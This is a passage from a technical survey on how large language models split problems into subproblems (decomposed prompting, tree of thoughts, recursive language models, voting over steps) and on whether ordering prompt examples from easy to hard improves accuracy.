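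Decomposed prompting (Khot et al.) also picks one subtask at a time but sends each to a specialized handler. A prompt called the decomposer includes examples that show which subtasks exist, and the model uses it to name the next one. Each handler has its own prompt and examples for carrying out its subtask. Ordinary code, called the controller, passes text between the decomposer and the handlers.

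To join the first letters of "Jack Ryan", the decomposer first calls a handler that splits the text into words. The controller adds the result to the decomposer's prompt, and the next subtask is to find the first letter of each word. A final handler joins J and R with a space between them. A handler need not be a language model. Khot and colleagues used a document search engine for questions that needed outside facts.

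Handlers can also split their own work further. GPT-3 was bad at finding the letter at a given position in a word, so the handler for that task first listed the letters with their positions and then picked one. The full system's accuracy stayed close to 100% on lists longer than those in its examples. As a control, Khot and colleagues put the entire procedure, with the same instructions, into a single chain-of-thought prompt. Accuracy dropped, so the instructions alone don't explain the full system's accuracy.

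Tree of thoughts handles a different difficulty, in which the model can see several possible next steps and doesn't know which will work. In the game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, one can take 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. Many other openings lead nowhere. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, have the model search as follows:

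1. The model proposes several possible first equations, each of which leaves three numbers.
2. A separate prompt rates whether those three numbers can still reach 24: sure, maybe or impossible. The scaffold samples each rating three times.
3. The scaffold keeps the five best-rated positions and drops the rest.
4. The model proposes next equations from each of the five, and the cycle repeats until one number is left.

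On 100 fairly hard games, GPT-4 succeeded 4% of the time with chain of thought and 74% with this search. Keeping only one position at each step still gave 45%. Yao and colleagues also sampled 100 chains of thought per game and got 49% when they counted a success if any chain was right, which is generous because a real user would have to find the right one. About 60% of the chains had already made the game unwinnable with their first equation, and a model that writes straight through can't go back and change it.

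The designer still has to choose the size of a step, which must be small enough for the model to suggest varied options and large enough for it to judge them. One equation suits the game of 24, while a short writing plan suits an essay. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues, 2025) points out that the branches of such a tree come from sampling and are not parts of the problem. The model discards most of them, whereas every subproblem in least-to-most prompting contributes to the answer.

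In ADaPT, the model first attempts the whole task, and the scaffold has it split the task only if the attempt fails. This avoids splitting easy tasks, but the scaffold needs some way to detect failure.

### Splitting the parts again

If a subproblem is still too hard, a system can split it again. Khot and colleagues did this to reverse lists. The decomposer cuts the list in half, sends each half back through the same procedure, and joins the reversed halves in the opposite order. It stops splitting at lists of about three words, which the model can reverse reliably. Chain of thought alone failed on lists longer than its examples. Writing the whole recursive procedure into one chain also failed, because the prompt became too long and tangled.

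Their designer had to write the recursive examples for that particular task. The method of Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues uses one set of examples for everything, with samples from arithmetic, coding and logic, and lets the model decide both how to split and when to stop. In simplified form, it works like this:

```
solve(problem):
    parts = ask_model_to_split(problem)

    if parts == "unit problem":
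        return ask_model_to_answer(problem)

    answers = {}
    for part in parts, in order of dependency:
        replace references in part with stored answers
        answers[part.id] = solve(part)

    return ask_model_to_merge(problem, parts, answers)
```

This method is distinctive because one subproblem can refer to the answer to another. Suppose the task is to replace each word in "worm, widow, car" with its length and then reverse the result. The model labels its first subproblem P-1, which asks for the lengths, and writes the second as a request to reverse the list {P-1}. The scaffold solves P-1 first and gets 4, 5, 3. It then replaces the label with those numbers and solves the second subproblem to get 3, 5, 4. Because a subproblem can refer to several others, the subproblems form a graph, and the scaffold can solve those that don't depend on each other at the same time.

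Each call contains only its own subproblem, not the original question or the other subproblems. This keeps prompts short, but the model has to copy everything relevant into each subproblem. Sometimes it writes a reference in the wrong format, and the next call contains an instruction to reverse a list but not the list itself. To guard against this, the merging prompt includes the original problem and tells the model that it may correct mistakes. In such cases the model usually ignores the subproblems and solves the whole problem directly.

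The number of calls grows quickly with each level of splitting. Splitting a problem in two, and each half in two again, takes 14 calls: seven to ask whether and how to split, four to answer the smallest parts and three to merge. In tests with Llama 3 70B, the extra calls helped only on longer inputs. With examples from the same task, the method began to beat least-to-most prompting on letter concatenation somewhere between 20 and 50 words. Below 20 words, splitting didn't help.

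### Recursive language models

Apart from the few handlers that run ordinary code, all these designs require the model to write out each subproblem as text, which becomes impractical when a problem has thousands of parts. In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), the model instead writes a program that splits the problem and calls a language model on each part.

The scaffold first stores the whole input as a variable in a Python session instead of pasting it into the prompt. The prompt gives the main model only the input's length, its beginning and instructions for accessing the rest. The main model then writes code to search, split and process the text, and this code can call a model inside a loop. For example, to find every expired contract in a large archive, the main model could write a few lines that send each contract to a second model and collect the answers.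 The scaffold shows the main model a shortened version of the code's printed output, and the main model writes more code until it stores a final answer.

The calls can nest. At depth 1, the code calls an ordinary language model. At greater depths, it can call another recursive model with its own Python session. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version at depth 0, in which the model could write code but not call other models. The table gives scores for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the calls.

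| Task | GPT-5 alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions across 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Questions about a code repository | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| Labelling and counting entries | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Finding matching pairs of entries | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

Much of the improvement came from giving the model access to the documents rather than from recursion. The 1,000 documents total at least 6 million tokens, far more than the 272,000 GPT-5 can read at once. Storing them outside the prompt and searching them with code raised the score to 88.0, and calls to another model added only about three points. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94.0 when it had the documents in a file.

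Recursion matters more in the last two rows, where the answer depends on nearly every entry and the model has to understand each one. Code alone can only match keywords. Letting the code call a model raised the counting score from 36.0 to 56.0, at an average cost of $0.43 per question, compared with $0.14 for GPT-5 alone. The tests have only 50 counting tasks and 20 pair tasks, so the two-point difference between depth 1 and depth 3 on counting is one task.

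Deeper recursion can also lower scores. With Qwen3-Coder, a large open model, the counting score fell from 48.0 at depth 1 to 32.0 at depth 3. Qwen3-Coder made more syntax errors than GPT-5, and each further level gave it more chances to make them. It also tended to call a model for everything, making thousands of calls for simple tasks, until Zhang and colleagues added a warning to its prompt.

Training can also teach a model to decompose tasks. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small model that had struggled with this scaffold, on 1,000 recorded runs by Qwen3-Coder. Its scores on the four tasks rose by a median of 28%, although the recorded runs were on unrelated tasks.

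Follow-up work in 2026 treats recursion as a way for a model to reason, with or without a Python session. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), the model writes special markers to open a subproblem and to return its answer. The system keeps a stack of contexts, and the model reads only the top one. When a subproblem is finished, its working is discarded and only the answer goes back to the context below. The formal definition allows computations that never return to the original problem and therefore give no answer, so the experiments cap the number of steps. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (September 2026) uses the same stack and studies how models learn to work this way through training.

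### Who should choose the split?

Designs have gradually let the model decide more about how to break down a problem. At one extreme, Graph of Thoughts requires the user to supply the subproblems and the links between them for every new problem, according to Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues. At the other, a recursive language model receives general instructions and a few code samples.

| Design | Who decides the split | When |
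|---|---|---|
| Graph of Thoughts | Designer or user | Before solving |
| Least-to-most | Both: the model imitates sample splits | Before solving |
| Dynamic least-to-most | Both: the designer sets the parsing stages, the model parses | Before solving |
| Plan-and-solve | Model | Before solving, within one response |
| Self-ask | Model | After each answer |
| Decomposed prompting | Both: the designer supplies the handlers, the model picks among them | After each answer |
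| Tree of thoughts | Both: the designer sets the step size, the model proposes and rates steps | During solving |
| ADaPT | Model | After a failed attempt |
| Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies | Model | Before solving, except where a part needs an earlier answer |
| Recursive language models | Model | During solving, by writing and revising code |

Letting the model decide how to split a problem makes a system easier to apply to new problems, but the model doesn't always split them well. Zhang and colleagues tested this on LongCoT-Mini, a set of long problems made of interdependent subproblems. They compared GPT-5.2 alone, the same model in their recursive scaffold, and the scaffold with added hints on how to split the problems.

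| Subject (% solved) | GPT-5.2 alone | Recursive | Recursive, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| All | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

Without hints, splitting problems into parts improved the model's overall results but made them much worse in two subjects. In mathematics, the model solved about a fifth as many problems when it chose its own split as when it answered directly. With hints, it did better than in either case, so it could use a good split but had failed to find one itself. Zhou and colleagues saw the same thing on GSM8K in 2022, with a far weaker model and far easier problems.

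Weaker help can also work. On the counting task, Zhang and colleagues put examples of successful runs in the prompt, and both the model's first split of the problem and its final score improved, even when the examples came from a different kind of task. This takes less work than writing hints for each type of problem, which requires someone who already knows how to break the problem down.

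## When does splitting a problem help, and when does it cost accuracy?

A poorly chosen split can ruin a solution, as GPT-5.2's mathematics scores showed. Even a correct split can reduce accuracy, because each added step adds a chance of error.

### Errors over many steps

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p and a single mistake spoils the result. The probability that it gets all n steps right is then pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, this is 37% for 100 steps, whether the model writes them in one answer or in 100 separate calls. But separate calls let a program check each step before the next one depends on it.

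A simple check is to ask for each step three times and take the majority answer. If each try is right with probability p, at least two of the three are right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 0.9997 when p is 0.99. All 100 steps then come out right about 97% of the time. If the model instead wrote the full solution three times, at least two of the three would be correct only 30% of the time. Both methods generate the same number of steps, but an error anywhere in a full solution makes that whole attempt wrong.

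This calculation assumes that the three tries fail independently and that accuracy is the same at every step. It also assumes that a program can tell whether two answers agree, which is easy for a move in a game but hard for a paragraph of argument.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether accuracy stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. Each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Models that answered without reasoning first were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

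Accuracy fell partly because the conversation grew longer and partly because the models' own mistakes stayed in it. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering did not. Starting a new call for each step keeps a model that doesn't reason first from seeing its old mistakes, although a wrong total passed into the new call stays wrong.

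### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo et al., 2025) took this approach to an extreme with a system called MAKER. It plays the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Models that tried to write the whole solution in one answer had mostly failed beyond five or six disks.

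MAKER makes at least three calls for each move:

1. The prompt gives the rules, a strategy for choosing moves, the previous move and the current position of the disks.
2. The model returns one move and the position that results.
3. The program discards any answer that is in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, since such answers are more often wrong.
4. It keeps asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, then passes the new position to the next prompt.

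If p is the chance of a right answer and all the wrong answers are identical, which is the worst case, the right answer wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ),

where k is the required lead. At p = 0.99, a lead of three leaves about one wrong move in a million, so the full puzzle would succeed about a third of the time. A lead of four raises that to 99%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need few extra votes per step.

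Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason before answering. It was wrong on roughly one move in a thousand, so a three-vote lead was enough, and MAKER completed the puzzle without an error. Voting settled most moves quickly, though one took 18 rounds.

Small steps also keep voting cheap. With a per-move accuracy of p = 0.99, the paper's cost formula implies that asking for 100 moves per call would cost nearly three times as much as asking for one. Asking for 1,000 would cost about 23,000 times as much, because two tries would hardly ever agree on the whole sequence.

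The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The prompt supplies the strategy, so the model doesn't have to work out how to split the task. Each move is the same kind of decision, with one correct answer, and three short lists contain all the information the next call needs. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short ordinary program could solve the puzzle. They chose it to test whether models can reliably carry out a known plan, and they leave finding the plan to later work.

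### Steps on which voting fails

Their theory also assumes that errors are independent. When they ran GPT-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random moves, it got no move wrong both times. This is good evidence of independence in this puzzle, but *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found that errors were not independent in a much shorter puzzle.

In Checkers Jumping, equal numbers of red and blue checkers swap sides along a row by sliding and jumping. The prompt again supplied the strategy, and the model made one move per call. With 11 checkers of each colour, the puzzle takes 143 moves, and voting on each step raised the success rate of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, from 14% to 76%. With 12 of each colour, it takes 168 moves, and the success rate with voting was only 16%.

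The average move was still easy, but on a few moves o4-mini was wrong more than half the time, usually because it left out a checker when copying a long row of identical ones. Extra votes make such a step less accurate. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, a majority vote is right 35% of the time with three votes and about 2% of the time with 101.

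Pushkin and Abbé's repair gives the model more context on the difficult moves. If the model's separate attempts at a move disagree, it predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and the program pools the predictions for that move. Moves that o4-mini got wrong when starting from the current position were often easier when it started from an earlier one. Success rose to 56% with 12 checkers of each colour and was 76% with 13. A solution with 13 used about 7 million tokens, compared with 1.5 million for voting alone.

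Different models failed on mostly different moves, so a vote among several models might also help. GPT-5.2 needed less splitting. On the larger boards, it did better when it could make several moves per call than when each call allowed only one.

### What goes missing between calls

In both puzzles, each call can pass the next a complete description of the position. Most problems are harder to summarize without losing information. In the cafeteria problem, the first call might pass on "23, 20, 6" and "how many apples now?" but omit that the cafeteria used 20 apples and bought 6. The next call would then have the numbers but no indication of which to subtract and which to add.

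*The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measures how much accuracy pipelines lose in this way. Its main pipeline has four stages. The first lists the numerical quantities and the question, a later stage sets up the arithmetic, and the last gives the answer in a fixed format. In one version, each stage after the first sees only the previous stage's output. In the other, each stage also sees the original problem. Both versions use the same model, stages, instructions and output length limit, so the difference in accuracy comes from what the stages can see. Bu and colleagues call this difference the decomposition tax.

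The table gives the percentage of problems solved on MATH-500, a selection from the MATH benchmark.

| Model | Pipeline, previous output only | Pipeline, with original problem | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12B | 15.0 | 55.5 | 79.5 |
| gemma-4-12B | 45.0 | 82.0 | 86.5 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5 | 78.0 | 81.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 55.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 |

The 40.5-point drop in accuracy for gemma-3-12B was the largest in the main set of tests, but drops were common. They were statistically clear for 17 of 20 models on this benchmark and for 16 of 20 on GSM-Hard, a harder version of GSM8K.

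The second version also gives the model more text, which might help regardless of what the text says. To check, Bu and colleagues took each GSM-Hard problem, replaced nearly every word with a blank while keeping the layout and word count, and added the result to the prompt. This recovered none of the lost accuracy for any of three models. A copy with half the words intact recovered almost none, presumably because a problem missing half its words is seldom solvable.

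Bu and colleagues made the most useful repair by changing one instruction in a three-stage pipeline. They told the stage that lists the quantities to include "every relationship stated between them" as well. The accuracy loss from splitting the problem fell from 36.5 points to 7.0 for gemma-3-12B, and it shrank for all nine models tested on MATH-500. Asking for prose instead of a list, without mentioning relationships, reduced gemma-3-12B's loss to 11.5 points.

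Showing the original problem again also works, but only at the stage after the one that drops information. In a pipeline that lost information between its second and third stages, showing gemma-3-12B the problem at the third stage recovered 23.5 of the 25 recoverable accuracy points. Showing it at the second stage instead lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. The same pattern held for all seven models on MATH-500. Bu and colleagues tried to predict from the instructions alone which stage would be harmed most, but their rule failed on new pipelines, so a designer has to test the stages one at a time.

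These results do not apply equally to every kind of decomposition. Least-to-most prompting carries earlier answers forward, while the pipeline here keeps only the last message. Part of the accuracy loss may therefore come from discarding earlier work rather than the original problem. The loss also looked smaller on the one non-mathematical task, joining the last letters of words, though only two models provided usable comparisons.

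The last column of the table shows the more serious drawback of splitting. Even when every stage included the original problem, the four-stage pipeline averaged 12 points below a single call across all the tests and scored higher in only 17 of 104 comparisons. For problems a model can already solve in one answer, the repairs mostly reduced a loss that the designer could have avoided by not splitting.

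### Several tasks in one prompt

Putting everything into one call can also lower accuracy. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts, then put several of them into one prompt. They also retested each question on its own in fresh runs, so lucky answers during selection cannot explain the drop.

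Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points of accuracy with ten questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Most of the smaller open models lost more. Nearly all the answers were well within the models' length limits, so those limits don't explain the losses.

Instead, the models wrote less reasoning about each question. Li and colleagues tagged every question so they could find the reasoning that dealt with it. In the open models, reasoning per question shrank roughly in proportion to kᵐ, where k is the number of questions and m was typically about −0.54. When ten questions were asked together, each therefore received about 29% of the reasoning it received alone. Li and colleagues call this an implicit budget because nobody had told the models to keep their answers short.

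Reasoning shrank by about the same proportion on easy and hard questions, but the hard ones needed the reasoning that was lost. Questions that took long reasoning when asked alone accounted for most of the new errors, while accuracy on short factual questions did not fall. For a given model, mostly the same questions failed across groupings, but the failing questions differed considerably between models.

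This is a reason to give a difficult subproblem its own call, though Li and colleagues grouped only independent questions of the same type. The parts of a split problem depend on each other, so separating them brings back the risk of losing information between calls. A designer can reduce both risks by giving each hard part its own call and including the original problem in it.

Separating every question wastes tokens on the easy ones. When Li and colleagues placed robust questions in large groups and fragile ones in small groups or alone, the models used 43% fewer tokens on average without losing accuracy. This required measuring each question's fragility beforehand. When a simple program predicted fragility for new questions instead, the saving was 31%, but for Claude Opus 5 the predictions saved almost no tokens and lowered accuracy by 2 points.

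### When the model doesn't know the facts

Some steps fail because the model lacks a fact, and arranging the calls differently cannot supply it. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, without access to a search engine, on 1,433 questions that each require several facts. One example is "Which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital?" A correct split is to list the founding members, then find their capitals, then pick the northernmost.

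Madhwal and colleagues checked every split by hand, so a bad split could not cause an error. They compared having the model answer the question directly, answer all the subquestions in one response, and answer them one at a time in separate calls.

Splitting questions into separate calls raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on Bamboogle, a set of two-step questions, from 31.7% to 61.0%. The model could evidently produce many of the facts but failed to combine them when it answered directly. With the same method, GPT-5.1 improved by only 2.4 points on Bamboogle and did worse on the other five sets, falling from 53.9% to 46.1% on MuSiQue, the hardest of those five to answer directly.

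Splitting was still useful for finding mistakes. If the direct answer and the split answer disagree, at least one must be wrong, so Madhwal and colleagues had the system reply "I don't know" in those cases. For Llama 3.3 70B on Bamboogle, this caught 90% of the wrong direct answers, whereas asking the model whether it was sure caught 37%. The method needs about 5.6 times as many tokens as a direct answer and misses any error that appears in both answers. GPT-5.1 often made the same mistake in both answers on CRAG, another question set, and asking the model whether it was sure worked better there.

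Madhwal and colleagues examined a sample of cases where the strongest models' direct and split answers disagreed. In 67% of them, both answers were wrong. Choosing the split answer would not have fixed those cases, but declining to answer would have avoided giving the user a false answer.

### Chain of thought as a series of choices

A chain of thought also breaks a problem into steps, but the model writes each step with access to the question and everything written so far. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, give a mathematical account of when this helps. They treat answering a question as choosing from a fixed number of options. The more options there are, the closer together they lie and the easier it is to pick the wrong one.

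In their theory, the error in choosing among m options grows in proportion to m^(2/d), where d is roughly the number of independent ways in which the inputs vary. Answering directly means choosing among all N possible answers at once, so the error is proportional to N^(2/d). A chain of n choices with m options each can reach the same N answers if mⁿ = N, but the errors from each choice add up, so the total is proportional to only n × m^(2/d).

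Suppose there are 4,096 possible answers and d is 4, so the error grows with the square root of the number of options. The values in the last column are relative and must be multiplied by a constant that shrinks with more training data.

| Number of choices | Options at each choice | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 64 |
| 2 | 64 | 16 |
| 3 | 16 | 12 |
| 4 | 8 | 11.3 |
| 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 12 | 2 | 17 |

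The first split brings most of the benefit. Beyond four choices, each choice is already easy, and further steps mostly add chances to fail. Uneven splits do worse than even ones. One choice among 4 options followed by one among 1,024 has a relative error of 34, compared with 16 for two choices among 64. Splitting a small problem increases the error. With only 4 possible answers, the relative error rises from 2 for a direct answer to 2.8 for two yes-or-no choices.

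In general, the best number of options per choice is e^(d/2), which is about 7.4 in this example. The theory therefore predicts that a chain of thought has a best length and that reasoning beyond it lowers accuracy.

Nadgir and colleagues found the predicted pattern in small models trained on artificial logic problems. Splitting problems evenly worked best, and extra steps lowered accuracy when each choice had few options. They also prompted Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V3 to reason at different lengths about mathematics problems. Errors were generally lowest at intermediate lengths, but no length was clearly best for the hardest competition problems. The researchers do not treat these prompting tests as proof.

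The theory leaves out much of what goes wrong in practice. It assumes that the model can recognise the plausible next steps and only has to choose among them, so it does not explain how a model finds a good split. It treats any wrong choice as final, although reasoning models often notice and correct their mistakes. It also assumes that every step has access to all the earlier ones, so no information is lost between steps. If the steps were separate calls, the gains from easier choices or from checking would have to make up for the information lost between calls.

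### When splitting should pay

The better a single call does, the more reliable each stage of a split must be to match it. Gemma-3-12B solved 79.5% of MATH-500 in one call. If a four-stage pipeline needs every stage to succeed, and the stages fail independently, each stage and its handover must work 94.4% of the time to match that score. When each stage was given only the previous output, the model scored 15%, which corresponds to about 62% per stage. Splitting has far more to gain where a single call nearly always fails, as with a million-move puzzle.

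*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) finds that splitting a very long text helps when a model loses more accuracy by reading the whole text at once than by reading its chunks separately. Splitting matched or beat the best single-call result on most of the tasks. It did worse on a task about inferring characters, where the chunks depend heavily on one another and no single chunk contains enough information.

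The rule for splitting also has to fit every problem. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) compares splitting at inference with training a model on answers assembled from the parts, after which the model answers each problem in one pass. Where the rule always held, splitting was generally more accurate. In one task, the untrained model answered 118 of 119 single commands correctly, so splitting left little room for error. Where the rule failed on some problems, the trained model did better because it could learn the exceptions. Splitting had the advantage of being given the correct split for each test problem, which a user would have to supply.

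If the rule fits, a designer can test the parts before a full run. Meyerson and colleagues tested a sample of moves to estimate how often each model was wrong and how many votes it would need. The sample has to be large enough to include the rare hard steps, since average accuracy can be 99% even when the model nearly always gets one step wrong. A designer cannot run this test where no one knows the correct split or the answers to the parts. The designer can still solve the problem both whole and split, and treat any disagreement between the answers as a warning, but this takes several times the compute of a single call.

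## Does it help to order the examples in a prompt from easy to hard?

Reordering the demonstrations in a prompt requires no extra calls to the model, whereas splitting a problem usually does. Experiments with in-context curricula, which order demonstrations from easy to hard, have found gains of up to six points but, about as often, almost no gain. The choice of demonstrations often matters more than their order.

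### Why order can matter

A typical language model processes each token using only the text before it, so earlier demonstrations can affect how it processes later ones, but not the reverse. The last demonstration is also the closest to the question.

Early results suggested that the order of examples matters a great deal. Lu and colleagues found in 2022 that reordering the same examples could move a model's score from near the best known result to the level of guessing, as *Let's Learn Step by Step* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) recounts. They generated many orders at random and used the spread of labels that the model predicted under each to choose a good one, rather than ranking the examples by difficulty.

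So some orders are much better than others, but this alone is not evidence for ordering from easy to hard. Eight demonstrations can appear in 40,320 different orders, and choosing a curriculum means assuming that the easy-to-hard order is among the good ones.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced part of the cause of this sensitivity to order inside three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. The task was to label sentences with arbitrary words, such as "foo" for pleasant remarks and "bar" for complaints. They measured the margin, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the right label's probability to the wrong label's. Shuffling twelve demonstrations left the average margin unchanged, but on half of the prompts it moved the margin by more than 1, which changes the odds by a factor of at least 2.7. The average margin in Qwen3-4B was 0.68, so a drop of that size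 would change the answer on a typical prompt from right to wrong.

The effect comes from two groups of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. About ninety "reader" heads attend to demonstrations of the same class as the question and copy their labels. They weight later demonstrations more heavily, giving the last one roughly 1.6 to 2.3 times the weight of the first. Another two dozen "brake" heads make the model less likely to choose the most recent label. When Gao and Gao disabled the brake heads, the model was biased towards the last label in the prompt. With both groups working, the biases cancel on average but not on every prompt.

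Labelling a sentence takes no chain of reasoning, so the same heads may not govern how a model uses worked solutions. The result still matters for anyone testing a curriculum, because a new order can change many individual answers without being better overall, and in a test on a few prompts those changes could easily look like an improvement.

### Difficulty judged by people or by the model

Liu and colleagues call their method in-context curriculum learning (ICCL). In its first version, five people, ranging from undergraduates to professors, ranked a fixed set of demonstrations by difficulty, and their average ranking set the order.

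The models read scientific text and had to identify why one paper cites another, how two sentences relate, and which terms and relations a passage contains. Liu and colleagues scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds. Compared with the same demonstrations in random order, the easy-to-hard order raised the average F1 from 41.2 to 47.2 for Mixtral-8x7B, from 39.4 to 43.2 for Llama 2 70B, and from 46.6 to 50.3 for Qwen1.5 72B.

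This comparison is the best evidence for an in-context curriculum because only the order of the examples changed. F1 rose in all nine combinations of task and model. A gain in just one would be weak evidence, since about half of all possible orders beat the average order. The gains ranged from 0.3 to 12.7 points, and three of the nine account for about two thirds of the total.

The second version chooses five demonstrations for each question, the ones most similar to it, and lets the model judge their difficulty. The measure is perplexity, or how surprising the model finds the correct label y for an example x:

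Comp(x, y) = exp(−log p(y | x)) = 1 / p(y | x).

An example whose correct label gets a probability of 0.5 has a complexity of 2, and one whose label gets 0.1 has a complexity of 10. Examples with lower complexity go first. Compared with the same five examples in random order, this order raised F1 by 0.5 to 3.1 points across two models and the three tasks.

The gains also depend on the model's training. Those results come from instruction-tuned models, which have had further training in following users' requests. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test on the versions without this tuning, the easy-to-hard order lowered scores by about 7% on average. They infer that models learn to use a curriculum during instruction tuning, although their experiment does not show what in that training would teach it.

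### Choosing examples and ordering them

If a method uses difficulty both to choose the demonstrations and to order them, the order may not have contributed to any improvement in its score.

In *Curriculum Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) take difficulty from human labels: the five levels of the MATH benchmark, the school grade of a science question, or the rating and acceptance rate of a programming exercise. Their method sorts the available examples into five levels and, from each level, takes the example most similar to the question. It then shuffles the chosen examples instead of ordering them by difficulty.

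The tests covered nine models with 3 to 13 billion weights. On MATH, choosing examples across difficulty levels beat choosing the five most similar examples by at most 0.53 points. Gains were sometimes larger on code, where CodeLlama 13B rose from 39.5% to 41.5%, solving about five more of the 256 tasks.

Vu and colleagues also tested the order itself. With the same kind of selection, Llama 2 7B scored 4.54% on MATH when the examples ran from easy to hard and 4.62% when they were shuffled, a difference of four problems in 5,000. They conclude that order has no significant effect, but a model that fails more than 95% of the problems is poorly suited to detecting one.

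In *Problem-Solving Logic Guided Curriculum In-Context Learning for LLMs Complex Reasoning*, Ma, Jiang and Huang (2025) measure difficulty by the number of operations a question requires. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3 8B to translate questions into sequences drawn from 13 operations, such as "select, project, group, superlative". An example can serve as a demonstration only if its whole sequence matches the start of the question's sequence. The preferred version of the method uses at most one example of each sequence length and orders them from shortest to longest, so each demonstration covers more of the question's operations than the one before.

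Using Llama 3 8B, this method averaged 72.4% on five sets of arithmetic and commonsense questions, compared with 70.1% for the best of seven other methods. Ma and colleagues also tested other ways of choosing among the qualifying examples, each with and without the ordering. The table lists their results with the other comparisons in which only the order changed.

| Experiment | Random order | Easy to hard |
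|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: Mixtral-8x7B, scientific text (F1) | 41.2 | 47.2 |
| Liu and colleagues: Llama 2 70B, scientific text (F1) | 39.4 | 43.2 |
| Liu and colleagues: Qwen1.5 72B, scientific text (F1) | 46.6 | 50.3 |
| Vu and colleagues: Llama 2 7B, MATH (%) | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Ma and colleagues: one example of each length (%) | 69.7 | 72.4 |
| Ma and colleagues: examples picked at random (%) | 71.2 | 71.7 |
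| Ma and colleagues: easiest examples (%) | 70.6 | 70.8 |
| Ma and colleagues: hardest examples (%) | 70.3 | 69.8 |

(Ma and colleagues print 70.1 for the unordered ladder, but their five scores average 69.7.)

Order made a clear difference only for the ladder. Ma and colleagues explain this by variety in difficulty, since sorting examples that are all about equally hard changes little. That is plausible, but the gain itself is uncertain. Nearly four fifths of it comes from the two smallest question sets, with 254 and 229 questions, where a score has a standard error of about three points. On the smaller of these, StrategyQA, the prompts contained only 1.8 demonstrations on average, so many had just one and could not be reordered. Yet the reported gain from ordering on StrategyQA was 5.7 points, the largest of the five.

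Selection alone did better. Examples picked at random from those with matching operations, and left in random order, scored 71.2%, compared with 67.5% for examples picked at random from the whole training set.

*D.Va* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) shows the value of selecting demonstrations even more clearly. It sets aside the solved example most similar to the question, then scores each other candidate by how well it helps the model answer that example, correcting for differences between the example and the real question. On eight language-understanding tasks, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64.9% with random demonstrations, 72.3% with the most similar ones and 75.4% with those D.Va chose. D.Va puts the chosen demonstrations in descending order of score, and because lower scores are better, the most promising one comes last, next to the question. This order is based on expected usefulness rather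 than difficulty, so D.Va's success is not evidence that ordering examples from easy to hard helps.

An easy-to-hard order always puts the hardest example next to the question. If models give extra weight to late examples, and the question is itself hard, the gains in the table may come entirely from that last example rather than from the gradual build-up. A comparison with random order cannot separate these explanations. A better test would compare the easy-to-hard order with one that keeps the hardest example last and shuffles the rest.

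### Practice problems that the model writes itself

Each of these methods needs a stock of solved examples. Luo, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Be Self-generated via Step by Step*, do without one by having the model write its own. Their method, LBS3, works as follows:

1. The model writes two problems that are related to the target but easier.
2. It solves each of them from scratch, step by step.
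3. It writes one or two problems analogous to the target, which should be about as hard.
4. It solves these with the easy problems and their solutions in the prompt. Each new solution joins the prompt for the next problem.
5. It solves the target with all the practice problems as demonstrations.

"Easier" here depends on how the model interprets the word. To check the difficulty of the practice problems, Luo and colleagues had GPT-4o rate a sample of them against their target problems. It rated the problems meant to be easier as easier than their targets, and the analogous ones as about equally hard or slightly harder.

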